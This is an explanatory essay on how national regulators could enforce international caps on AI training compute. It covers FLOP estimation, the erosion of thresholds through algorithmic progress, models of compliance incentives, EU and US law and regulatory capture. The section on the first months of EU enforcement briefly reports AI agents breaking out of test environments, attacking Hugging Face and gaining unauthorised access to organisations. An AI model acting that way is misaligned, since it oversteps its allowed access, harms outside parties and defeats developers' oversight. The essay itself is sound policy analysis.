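# Enforcement of international compute-use thresholds by national regulators

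## What a compute threshold is and why national enforcement is in doubt

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model, above which a legal consequence follows. Lawmakers measure it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Training a large model takes so many operations that thresholds are written as powers of ten. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and a 2023 United States executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set one at 10^26. Developers who exceeded either threshold had to report to the government and take safety measures, but could continue training.

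A compute cap is stricter because it makes training above the line illegal. Several researchers have drafted treaties under which many states would adopt the same cap, though no such treaty was in force in late 2026. Each state's own regulator would probably enforce the cap. That regulator would answer to a government that gains when someone exceeds the cap, and would often draw its staff and expertise from an industry that gains too. Nobody has tried this approach with compute, but governments have tried it with whaling, fishing, budget deficits, carbon emissions, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear weapons, with very uneven results.

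### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into training a model. For the usual kind of language model there is a short way to estimate it. A model consists of parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to make a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter (one multiplication, one addition). It then runs backward to work out how each parameter should change, which costs about twice as much. That makes six operations per parameter per token, a figure that Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, already used:

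training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The estimate is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the training budget Meta gives in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). The formula assumes a dense model, one that uses all its parameters on every token. For some newer designs, which activate only a fraction of their parameters at a time, only the active parameters count. The formula also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the texts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's research service, includes that computation for Llama and gets 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP, a difference of about 6 percent.

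The other method estimates compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the peak speed of each, the training time, and the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach, known as utilisation. Meta used 16,384 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, each with a peak close to 10^15 FLOP per second. Utilisation is typically between 20 and 60 percent. If it were 40 percent, Meta's cluster would need about 67 days to do 3.8 × 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods agree to within a factor of two even when an outsider has to guess some of the inputs. They recommend that regulators ask for both, because a mismatch is a sign that something is wrong.

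A twofold difference between methods is tolerable when the only consequence is a report. It is less so under a prohibition, because a run at 90 percent of the cap by one method could be at 180 percent by the other. The larger ambiguity is what to count. A recital of the EU's AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, would count only pre-training, the main training run, arguing that fine-tuning is usually around 1 percent of the total and that many different firms repeat it. Combined models are also ambiguous. If a developer trains ten models at 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one, adding their compute gives 10^26 FLOP, but the default rule that Erben and colleagues propose counts only the largest component, which gives 10^25. They concede that a developer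 could use this rule to hide FLOP. These technical disagreements are reasonable, and they allow a regulator that would rather not find a breach to decline to find one in good faith.

### Thresholds, caps and limits on speed

Most scholarly arguments for compute thresholds support using them as triggers. Heim and Koessler defend them as a first filter that identifies models deserving a closer look, after which test results determine what the developer must do. If the threshold catches a harmless model, the result is some unnecessary testing. A cap has no such testing step to correct the mistake. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, describes proposals that combine triggers with a cap, in which nobody may train a model in the top tier except, for instance, a multinational safety consortium or a developer with strong evidence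 that its run is safe.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) sets out what a working cap would require. States would have to prohibit training runs above a given size, gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that would make the threshold obsolete, and open all of this to checks by other states. The plan is demanding, in keeping with the aims of Barnett's employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development. But the list is useful because it shows how much of the work would fall to domestic authorities, with international measures added to it.

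A cap also demands more of a firm than a threshold does, because the firm must give up the model rather than just complete paperwork and tests. A good record of complying with reporting duties is therefore weak evidence of how the same firms would respond to a cap.

A limit on total FLOP also differs from a limit on computing speed, measured in FLOP per second, as the distance a car has travelled differs from its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of an NVIDIA A100, an older chip with a peak of 3.12 × 10^14 FLOP per second, which performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. The American executive order used both kinds of limit, the first for models and the second for computing clusters. A developer with less computing speed can reach the same total by running its chips for longer. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H100s reach 10^25 FLOP in about 29 days, and 1,000 H100s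 take about 290 days.

An inspector can check a limit on computing speed by counting chips, but to check a limit on total FLOP, the inspector must know what the chips were doing for months and whether several separate jobs were really one. Barnett's plan therefore pairs a cap on training with a limit on the size of unmonitored clusters. For the same reason, he worries about distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run over many sites that are each small enough to be legal.

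### Why lawmakers chose compute, and what it misses

Lawmakers want to regulate dangerous capabilities, and they use training compute as a proxy because more compute tends to produce more capable models and developers know the figure early. Erben and colleagues estimate that one to three weeks before the main training run begins, a firm can be sure it will cross a threshold. Capabilities can be tested only once a model exists, which is too late for a rule meant to prevent that model from being built.

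Compute is also expensive. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, so a high threshold does not affect universities and small firms. Unlike algorithms and datasets, which anyone can copy, chips are physical and sit in large buildings that draw a lot of power. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that a single company, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, which gives regulators few places to monitor.

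A threshold based on training compute misses some risks. Models of proteins or toxic molecules can be dangerous with a small fraction of the compute used to train a general language model, and the American order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, while adding little to the total counted. Developers can also let a finished model compute for longer on each question, which a limit on training does not cover.

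Erben and colleagues say compute thresholds would fail entirely if developers kept the same base models and made them much more capable through later training that uses little compute. They saw no sign of this in 2025. The evidence since then is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still estimates that the training compute of the largest models is growing about fivefold a year. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho observes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the likelier explanation.

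### How a fixed number ages

Even where compute tracks capability well, the relationship changes over time, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute a developer needs for the same result. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, a run of C operations after t years achieves what C × r^t operations would have achieved at the start. With r = 3, a run of 10^25 FLOP three years after the law came into force achieves what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, or 27 times as much compute, at the start. A cap fixed at 10^25 FLOP would by then permit models that its drafters had meant to forbid.

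How fast this happens is very uncertain. The figure of 3 comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a study of 231 models that found the compute requirement halving about every 8 months, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. The International AI Safety Report gives 2 to 6 times a year. Ho's own best guess is about 10 times a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50. At the top end, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates a halving every two months. The table shows what each rate would do to a cap of 10^25 FLOP over three years.

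| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | What a 10^25 run equals, in starting-year terms | Where the cap must move to hold capability constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | low end of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | Epoch AI, study of 231 models | 2.7 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 10 times | Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | 10^28 | 10^22 |
| 60 times | MIRI | 2.2 × 10^30 | 4.6 × 10^19 |

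The last row describes a cap that no regulator could police, because one A100 running at full speed could break it in under two days. The row should probably not be taken at face value, since all these rates come from a world without a cap. The underlying data are also thin. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) mentions a comparison that implies progress of 5^12 times a year, about 240 million, simply because GPT-5 came out a month after a rival of similar ability that had used five times the compute.

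A binding cap may also slow the efficiency gains that make a threshold outdated. Some of the measured gain comes from training small models on the output of larger ones, which would not be available under a cap. Some of it also depends on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, and found the Transformer 6.3 times more efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient at 3 × 10^16. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two such scale-dependent changes, which would make much of it a by-product of ever larger training runs rather than a series of separate inventions. Its experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP and it extrapolated the results to 10^23, so this evidence is suggestive at best. If the largest legal run stopped growing, that part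 of the progress should stop too, though gains from better data would continue. A gain of about 3 times a year seems a sensible planning figure under a cap, and regulators would still have to revise the threshold every year or so.

There are respectable arguments for loosening a threshold when it is revised. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's from 10^25 to 10^26 because they expect more models to pass the lower one than the regulator could assess. Society may also learn to live with models that once seemed risky. The law-journal article on compute thresholds lists pressure from developers among the things that will shape such revisions, and notes that regulators will need experts from industry to make them. A regulator could also favour its own industry without ignoring any violations, by leaving the number unchanged. At 3 times a year, the cap would in effect loosen by a factor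 of 27 in three years.

### In what sense compute is a shared resource

Companies and governments own chips and can shut others out of using them, which is one of the properties that make compute easy to regulate. A compute cap therefore differs from a fishing quota, which shares out something that belongs to everyone. But states share the risk that large training runs create. A model that helps people build pathogens or attack computer networks is a danger well beyond the country that trained it, while most of the profit and strategic advantage stays in that country.

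Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten states can host a large training run that brings the host a benefit worth 10 and imposes an expected harm worth 2 on every state, including the host. A host gains 8 overall, so it allows the run, although the ten states together lose 10. If all ten do the same, each gains 10 from its own run but suffers 20 in harm from all the runs, leaving it 10 worse off than if none had trained. All ten would therefore benefit from a cap that held, but each would do better still by breaking it while the other nine complied. Overfishing has the same structure, with fish as the shared resource instead of the capacity to absorb risk.

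Late enforcement is less useful for compute thresholds than for fishing. A shrinking fish stock can often recover once boats stay in port, but a trained model is a file, about a terabyte for the leading open models, and Barnett argues that a state could probably never prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. A penalty imposed a year after a training run may deter the next run, but it doesn't remove the model that was already trained.

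Governments also disagree about how large the harm is, or whether it exists. In the invented example, a government that estimates the harm at zero counts only the benefit of 10, so it will regard the cap as a loss that other countries persuaded it to accept.

### Two ways a regulator can be interested

A regulator has an interest in breaches of its own rule when its government, members or staff gain from them. This can happen in two ways, which need different remedies.

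On the first route, the government is itself bound by the cap but wants AI that would exceed it. Barnett notes that a state that slows its own AI development alone risks falling behind its rivals, and the UN board observes that major powers increasingly treat frontier AI as a matter of national security. A government in that position can weaken enforcement without ordering its regulator to ignore violations. It can underfund the office, leave the director's post empty, or signal that a certain company matters to national defence. Even completely honest staff would not help much, because they would lack the money or the authority to act.

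The other route is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. The government may sincerely want the cap, but most people who understand large training runs work, have worked or hope to work for the firms that conduct them, and those firms supply most of the information the regulator relies on. A willing government can counter this by paying regulators more, making officials wait before joining a regulated firm, publishing decisions and letting outsiders challenge inaction in court, but none of these measures works against a government that is itself the source of the problem.

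In AI the routes are likely to overlap, because a country's leading developer may be both a large taxpayer and a military supplier. Barnett lists company influence among the developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, partly because it makes states more likely to refuse international verification, which is how one state checks whether another is complying. He classes this influence as reversible, unlike the spread of algorithms. That seems right in principle, but the firms would presumably have the most influence just when a government tried to reduce it.

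### When a firm would comply

A simple condition helps to show where an interested regulator does its damage. Let p be the chance that someone detects a breach, q the chance that the regulator then acts on it, F the fine, and g the firm's gain from exceeding the cap. A firm that weighs only the expected money complies if

p × q × F > g

Suppose, for illustration, that the fine is $1.5 billion, the chance of detection is 0.8 and the gain from a breach is $500 million. Then 0.8 × $1.5 billion is $1.2 billion, and the expected fine exceeds the gain if q, the share of known breaches on which the regulator acts, is above 500/1,200, or about 0.42.

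That is harder to achieve than it sounds, because q is the product of the probabilities of four steps. Regulators have to open a case, find that the firm broke the rule, and impose the full fine, and the fine has to survive appeals and lobbying until the firm pays it. If each step has an 80 percent chance (again an invented figure), q is 0.41 and the firm trains, even though no individual official has been especially lenient.

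Larger fines can make up for a low q only up to a point. At q = 0.1 the fine in the example would have to exceed $6.25 billion, and a regulator that hesitates to impose a fine of $1.5 billion is unlikely to impose one four times as large. If the fine stays at $1.5 billion and p drops below one third, no value of q is high enough. In practice p and q tend to fall together, because an office that does not want to act on breaches has little reason to look for them. And g could be far above $500 million if a firm believes that the next model will decide who leads the market. In that case a fine is the wrong instrument, and the regulator would have to prevent the run, for example by cutting off access to chips. Early notice makes that possible in principle, but prevention, like a fine, depends on the regulator's willingness to act.

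For compute, detecting breaches (p) is mainly an engineering problem, and people are working on it. Cloud companies already record chip-hours for billing, authorities could keep a register of large clusters, and employees could report violations if the law protected them. Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is probably out of reach without new legal powers or international agreements, but they can specify what those would be. There is no comparable engineering for acting on breaches (q). The evidence on q comes from older regimes, in which officials often had a fair idea of who was over the limit and then had to decide whether to act. The case studies of whaling, fishing, deficits and emissions are largely about that decision. They also provide evidence on two ways to take it away from interested parties: automatic penalties, which follow from a measured breach without a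 new vote, and measurement by an outsider who is not bound by the cap and does not report to anyone who is.

The condition does not help when the state itself breaks the cap. If a defence ministry trains the model, a fine moves money from one public account to another, and F is effectively zero. If a private firm does the training with the government's quiet approval, F may be large on paper, but q is close to zero. In both cases, any real penalty has to come from other states, for instance through trade measures or a halt in chip supplies, and the chance of detection depends on what those states can see. Barnett expects governments to resist the tracking of chips in military data centres, and thinks some might stockpile hardware before a ban took effect. The UN board adds that even basic facts such as a site's location and capacity could reveal strategic information. The national regulator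 only supplies figures, which rival governments may have good reason not to believe.

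## Compute thresholds in European and American law

The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is in force, and only the European Commission enforces it. The American federal threshold of 10^26 FLOP lasted less than fifteen months, after which California and New York adopted the same number in their own laws. Crossing these thresholds triggers legal duties but is not prohibited, so they bear only indirectly on a cap. They still show who ends up enforcing a compute threshold, what the enforcer can see, and how easily a government can drop it.

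### What crossing 10^25 FLOP does in Europe

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose AI models, which can do many different kinds of task. It imposes heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", meaning those that could harm public health, safety or society on a large scale. A model belongs to that class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Judging capabilities takes time and invites argument, so the law also uses training compute as a proxy. The Commission's *Article 51*, in the version that includes the July 2026 amendments, sets out a presumption that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

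The company that puts the model on the market, which the Act calls the provider, must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The Act does not prohibit training a model with 10^25 FLOP or any larger amount. As a last resort, the Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market, but only for a breach of duties or a serious risk, and the provider could keep the model and sell it elsewhere.

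The Act only partly specifies which compute to count. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers should in general count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. A company that generates 100 synthetic training examples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are public. A company that merges several models must count the compute that went into the merged parts, which seems stricter than the largest-component rule that Erben and colleagues proposed. Providers may leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, and training auxiliary models, such as those that score a model's answers during training.

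The counting rule may also leave out the training of a parent model used for distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. Suppose a company trains a parent with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and keeps it in-house, then uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP on a smaller model, including the compute for generating its training data with the parent. The smaller model stays below the threshold even though much of its ability comes from a run well above it. Whether the parent falls under the Act depends on whether the company places it on the European market. The Commission could still designate the smaller model based on its capabilities, which is a reasonable backstop when the threshold only triggers obligations. A cap with the same counting rule would need another way to cover the parent.

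Providers may choose their own estimation method, provided they believe the result is accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that honestly estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold, and still have followed the guidelines. Under a cap, the obvious fix would be to apply the limit to the estimate plus its margin of error.

### Notifying, contesting and changing the number

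A provider must notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or it learns that the model will. Companies allocate chips long before they train, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, the two weeks start then. If it is below, the provider has to keep monitoring its compute use in case the total passes the threshold. In the notification, the provider gives the figure to two significant digits and explains its method.

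The process starts with the company's own compute figure. If a company does not report a model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the company.

Along with its notification, a provider can argue that its model is an exception. It must provide evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and its duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The provider has to show that the model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models or for some other reason poses no systemic risk. Safeguards don't count towards this, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing a risk that still exists. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the provider, who must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and the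 provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

Under the guidelines, the standard for "the most advanced models" rises as the frontier advances. A model trained with just over 10^25 FLOP was plainly among the leaders when the law was drafted, but a few years later it may be ordinary, and its provider then has a good argument for exemption. The threshold can therefore loosen case by case while the number in the law stays the same. This suits a rule meant to direct attention to the frontier, but it would be a serious flaw in a cap, because each advance by the leading firms would excuse the next firm behind them from the limit.

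To change the threshold, the Commission must adopt a delegated act, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within a set period. Article 51 requires the Commission to do so when technical progress makes it necessary. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that experts and EU governments had urged an update because tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months, but that the Commission had not committed to one. Erben and colleagues had advised aiming the threshold at the 10 to 20 most advanced models and reviewing it regularly.

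Following that advice would raise the threshold over time, whereas a cap would need to be lowered. The EU's procedure for regularly revising the threshold is about as convenient as one could design, but the EU had not used it by the time enforcement began.

### Why the job went to Brussels

The EU usually leaves the enforcement of its laws to national authorities, and the AI Act does so for most AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. But the Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, which the Commission does through its AI Office. The Act's explanatory recitals justify this by the advantage of pooling expertise at European level. Few companies provide these models, each sells the same model across the EU, and so few people can evaluate a frontier model that 27 separate national teams would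 be wasteful.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, adds an argument based on experience with the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. National data protection authorities enforce that law, and critics have accused some of them of making inconsistent decisions and having too few resources. A single enforcer avoids that fragmentation and prevents member states from attracting AI companies by offering a gentler regulator for this part of the law.

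So far, national implementation of the AI Act seems largely consistent with this argument. Each member state was supposed to name a single contact point for market surveillance by 2 August 2025. By March 2026 only 8 of the 27 had reported one to the Commission, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. In July the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The reasons given in the amending law are late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). In October a legal consultant quoted in Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026) said member states were still setting up these authorities.

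The Commission was ready when its powers began, but most national governments were late, and their delay helped to postpone the rules themselves. The comparison is a little unfair to the member states, which had to build authorities for a wide range of products. The Commission had to deal with a few dozen companies and already had officials who knew how to investigate large firms. Missing a deadline for naming a contact point is also weak evidence of how strict an authority will later be.

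The EU has since moved further towards central enforcement. The July amendments gave the AI Office responsibility for AI systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and for those built into very large online platforms. Prohibited uses are handled differently. National authorities and the AI Office share enforcement of the ban on "nudification" apps, which began on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7 percent of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). If legislators added a compute cap to the Act as a prohibition, the Commission would not automatically be its only enforcer.

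Europe could centralise enforcement because it already had a supranational body with its own staff, the power to fine companies, and a court to enforce its decisions. States that agreed on a worldwide cap would have no comparable body. The Commission also has unusually little reason to be lenient, since the Act will mostly police companies from outside Europe, as The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* points out. France's Mistral is an exception, and Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament who follow the law, wants capital for more European alternatives. If those succeed, the Commission will be closer to the position of regulators in Washington or Beijing, who would have to enforce a cap against domestic firms. For now, Europe's treatment of American laboratories is a poor guide to how a state treats its own.

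### The first four months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model directly, require changes to it or its withdrawal, and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 percent would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. He gives a lower limit of 1 percent for firms that refuse information or access, but Mondaq, which publishes law firms' commentary, applies the 3 percent limit to these refusals too. That fits the wording of the Act's article on fines.

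The unit responsible for evaluating frontier models had 36 staff when the powers began. Five members of the European Parliament from different political groups had warned in May that the AI Office lacked the resources for its tasks. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

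In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, a note written before August, the European Commission said it would first use "technical compliance dialogues" with companies and turn to formal powers when dialogue was insufficient. It nevertheless sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on the 29th according to Mondaq. One set went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation, and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues.

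The AI Office came into conflict with the laboratories over a set of incidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (models that act on their own through software tools) broke out of test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. None of the reported questions concerned whether a company had counted its FLOP correctly. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which draws on the same report, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office thought these insufficient.

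The case depends on whether the law covers a model before its developer sells it, a question that a cap would also raise. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption puts testing outside the AI Office's authority. The European Commission's guidelines take a broader view. They treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run through release and later updates, and they say the provider should manage systemic risk throughout. But the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. If the Court agreed with the lawyers, the EU would have little power over a dangerous model that a company trained and used only for its own research, which is one of the cases a cap on training is supposed to prevent.

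On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models had caused them and which had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Portuguese journalists that companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission still lacked a full picture and had learned of some cases from the press. Her account appears in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) and, at greater length, in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She added that companies sometimes seemed not to know what their own agents were doing.

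As far as public reports show, the Commission had by early December imposed no fine under these powers, ordered no change to a model and left the threshold at 10^25. Four months is too short to conclude much from this, but the Commission has a longer record under the Digital Services Act, its law for large online platforms. *Soziale Medien*, an article on the German regional news site inSüdthüringen, reports that the Commission has supervised the largest platforms since April 2023, reached preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases, and fined three companies: AliExpress (€550 million), Temu (€200 million) and X (€120 million). This record suggests that any fine will take years, but 3 in 20 isn't an estimate of how often the Commission acts on a known breach, because some of the other cases are still open and it closed one against Meta in return for concessions. The Commission defends its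 pace by saying that its decisions have to survive in court. Under a cap, a decision that slow would come long after the developer had finished the model.

### The American threshold and its revocation

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 introduced the first American compute threshold. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about their training plans, how they protected the finished model against theft, and the results of safety tests. The order also covered owners of very large computing clusters and let the department revise the technical limits. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make these reports quarterly, but never issued a final version.

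President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. Three days later he signed another order, directing agencies to review the actions they had taken under Biden's and undo any that hindered American leadership in AI. Because Congress had never voted on the threshold, the president could remove it without a vote. Its removal also didn't depend on companies lobbying an enforcement office or winning in court, or on officials overlooking a breach.

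The chance of a penalty fell to zero because there was no longer a rule to break. A threshold in a statute would have been harder to remove, and one in a treaty harder still, though governments can leave treaties. The episode also shows that a regulator's independence gives limited protection when the government can abolish the rule it enforces.

State legislation kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied to models above that threshold that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in part that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous. In September 2025 he signed a lighter law, SB 53, which uses the same threshold and counts the operations used in later fine-tuning. Developers of models above the threshold have to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office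 of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and may not punish employees who raise serious safety concerns. Those with annual revenue above $500 million also have to publish a safety framework and follow it.

New York followed in December 2025 with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed after the legislature's leaders agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. In both states, the elected attorney general sues for penalties.

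| Rule | Threshold | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | European Commission, through the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Department of Commerce | None of its own | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
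| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones, so Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the European threshold and below the American ones. The penalties differ even more. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3 percent would be $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. A $1 million fine may well be enough to make a company publish a document it has mostly written already, but it would not deter the $500 million breach in the earlier example, even if detection and punishment were certain.

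Congress could override both state thresholds by passing a federal law, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told officials to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws they considered burdensome, and asked for a draft federal law to override such laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, but if Congress overrode the state thresholds without setting its own, the United States would again have none.

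After the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. According to The Next Web, it would require developers to remain technically able to slow down or shut off their models. The bill would apply to models that cost $100 million or more to train. A dollar threshold is easier to audit from company accounts than one in FLOP, but it also loosens over time, because falling chip prices let developers buy more compute for the same money.

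### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The signers state that they believe each company should adopt four layers of controls and audits. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and spoke of a large element of self-policing.

In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for security risks, examines the pact's wording. By law, agreements that CFIUS negotiates with companies must be effective, verifiable, and open to monitoring and enforcement. A sentence saying that companies "believe" they "should" do something meets none of these requirements, because nobody could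 show that a signer had broken it. The companies use the word "will" only when they promise to meet regularly and work out standards. According to the article, the pact is also less detailed than the voluntary commitments the Biden administration obtained in 2023.

The accord creates no duty that a compute threshold could trigger, and it gives no public body the right to inspect anything. It could still be useful if the meetings produce standards that a legislature later makes compulsory, or if outside auditors gain experience from it. But it does not change the commercial reasons for training larger models, which a cap would have to overcome.

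### How far industry shapes the rules

Regulatory capture is hard to measure because an official may make the same decision whether a company offers a good argument or the prospect of a job. The most direct study is *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), for which Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy what capture would look like, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts worried most about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that served some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen of the 17 mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, 10 mentioned the influence of industry money and access on academics, and 9 mentioned the control of information.

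These are the impressions of a small group, and the counts measure how many people named a channel, not how much it changed any law. Still, they suggest that regulatory capture may be well under way before a regulator exists. Even without bribes, officials who have come to see a threshold as a burden on innovation will set it high and review it rarely.

The history of the state laws is consistent with industry influence but does not prove it. California's legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 shortly before they passed it, and technology companies had opposed such audits in earlier bills. New York's legislature first approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the agreement with Governor Hochul cut these to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm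 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act, as its first target in the 2026 congressional elections. The industry is divided, however. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 and gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Legislators also weaken bills for other reasons, including doubts about whether a new rule will work.

Company support for audits also calls for caution. The six signers of the White House Accord endorse audits in principle, but large developers can comply with an audit law more easily than small ones because they already have the staff and documents it would require. An audit's independence also depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. If the developer does, an auditor who reports too many problems risks losing the next contract, and the audit no longer provides the independent measurement that a cap would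 need.

People also move between the laboratories and the public bodies that test their models. Paul Christiano, who had led language model safety research at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. Jade Leung left OpenAI's governance team for the British institute and became its chief technology officer. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. These moves show how small a pool a regulator would have to recruit from. They do not show that anyone acted improperly, and the institutes evaluate models but do not issue fines.

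Those who worry about regulators hiring from the laboratories are usually told that the expertise hardly exists anywhere else, and the evidence from Europe supports this. Christoph observes that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators than officials, and the Commission promises in its guidelines to make allowances for methods that are still inconsistent. A regulator that refused to hire from the laboratories would probably understand less of what companies told it, and would rely on their explanations instead of on former laboratory engineers on its own staff.

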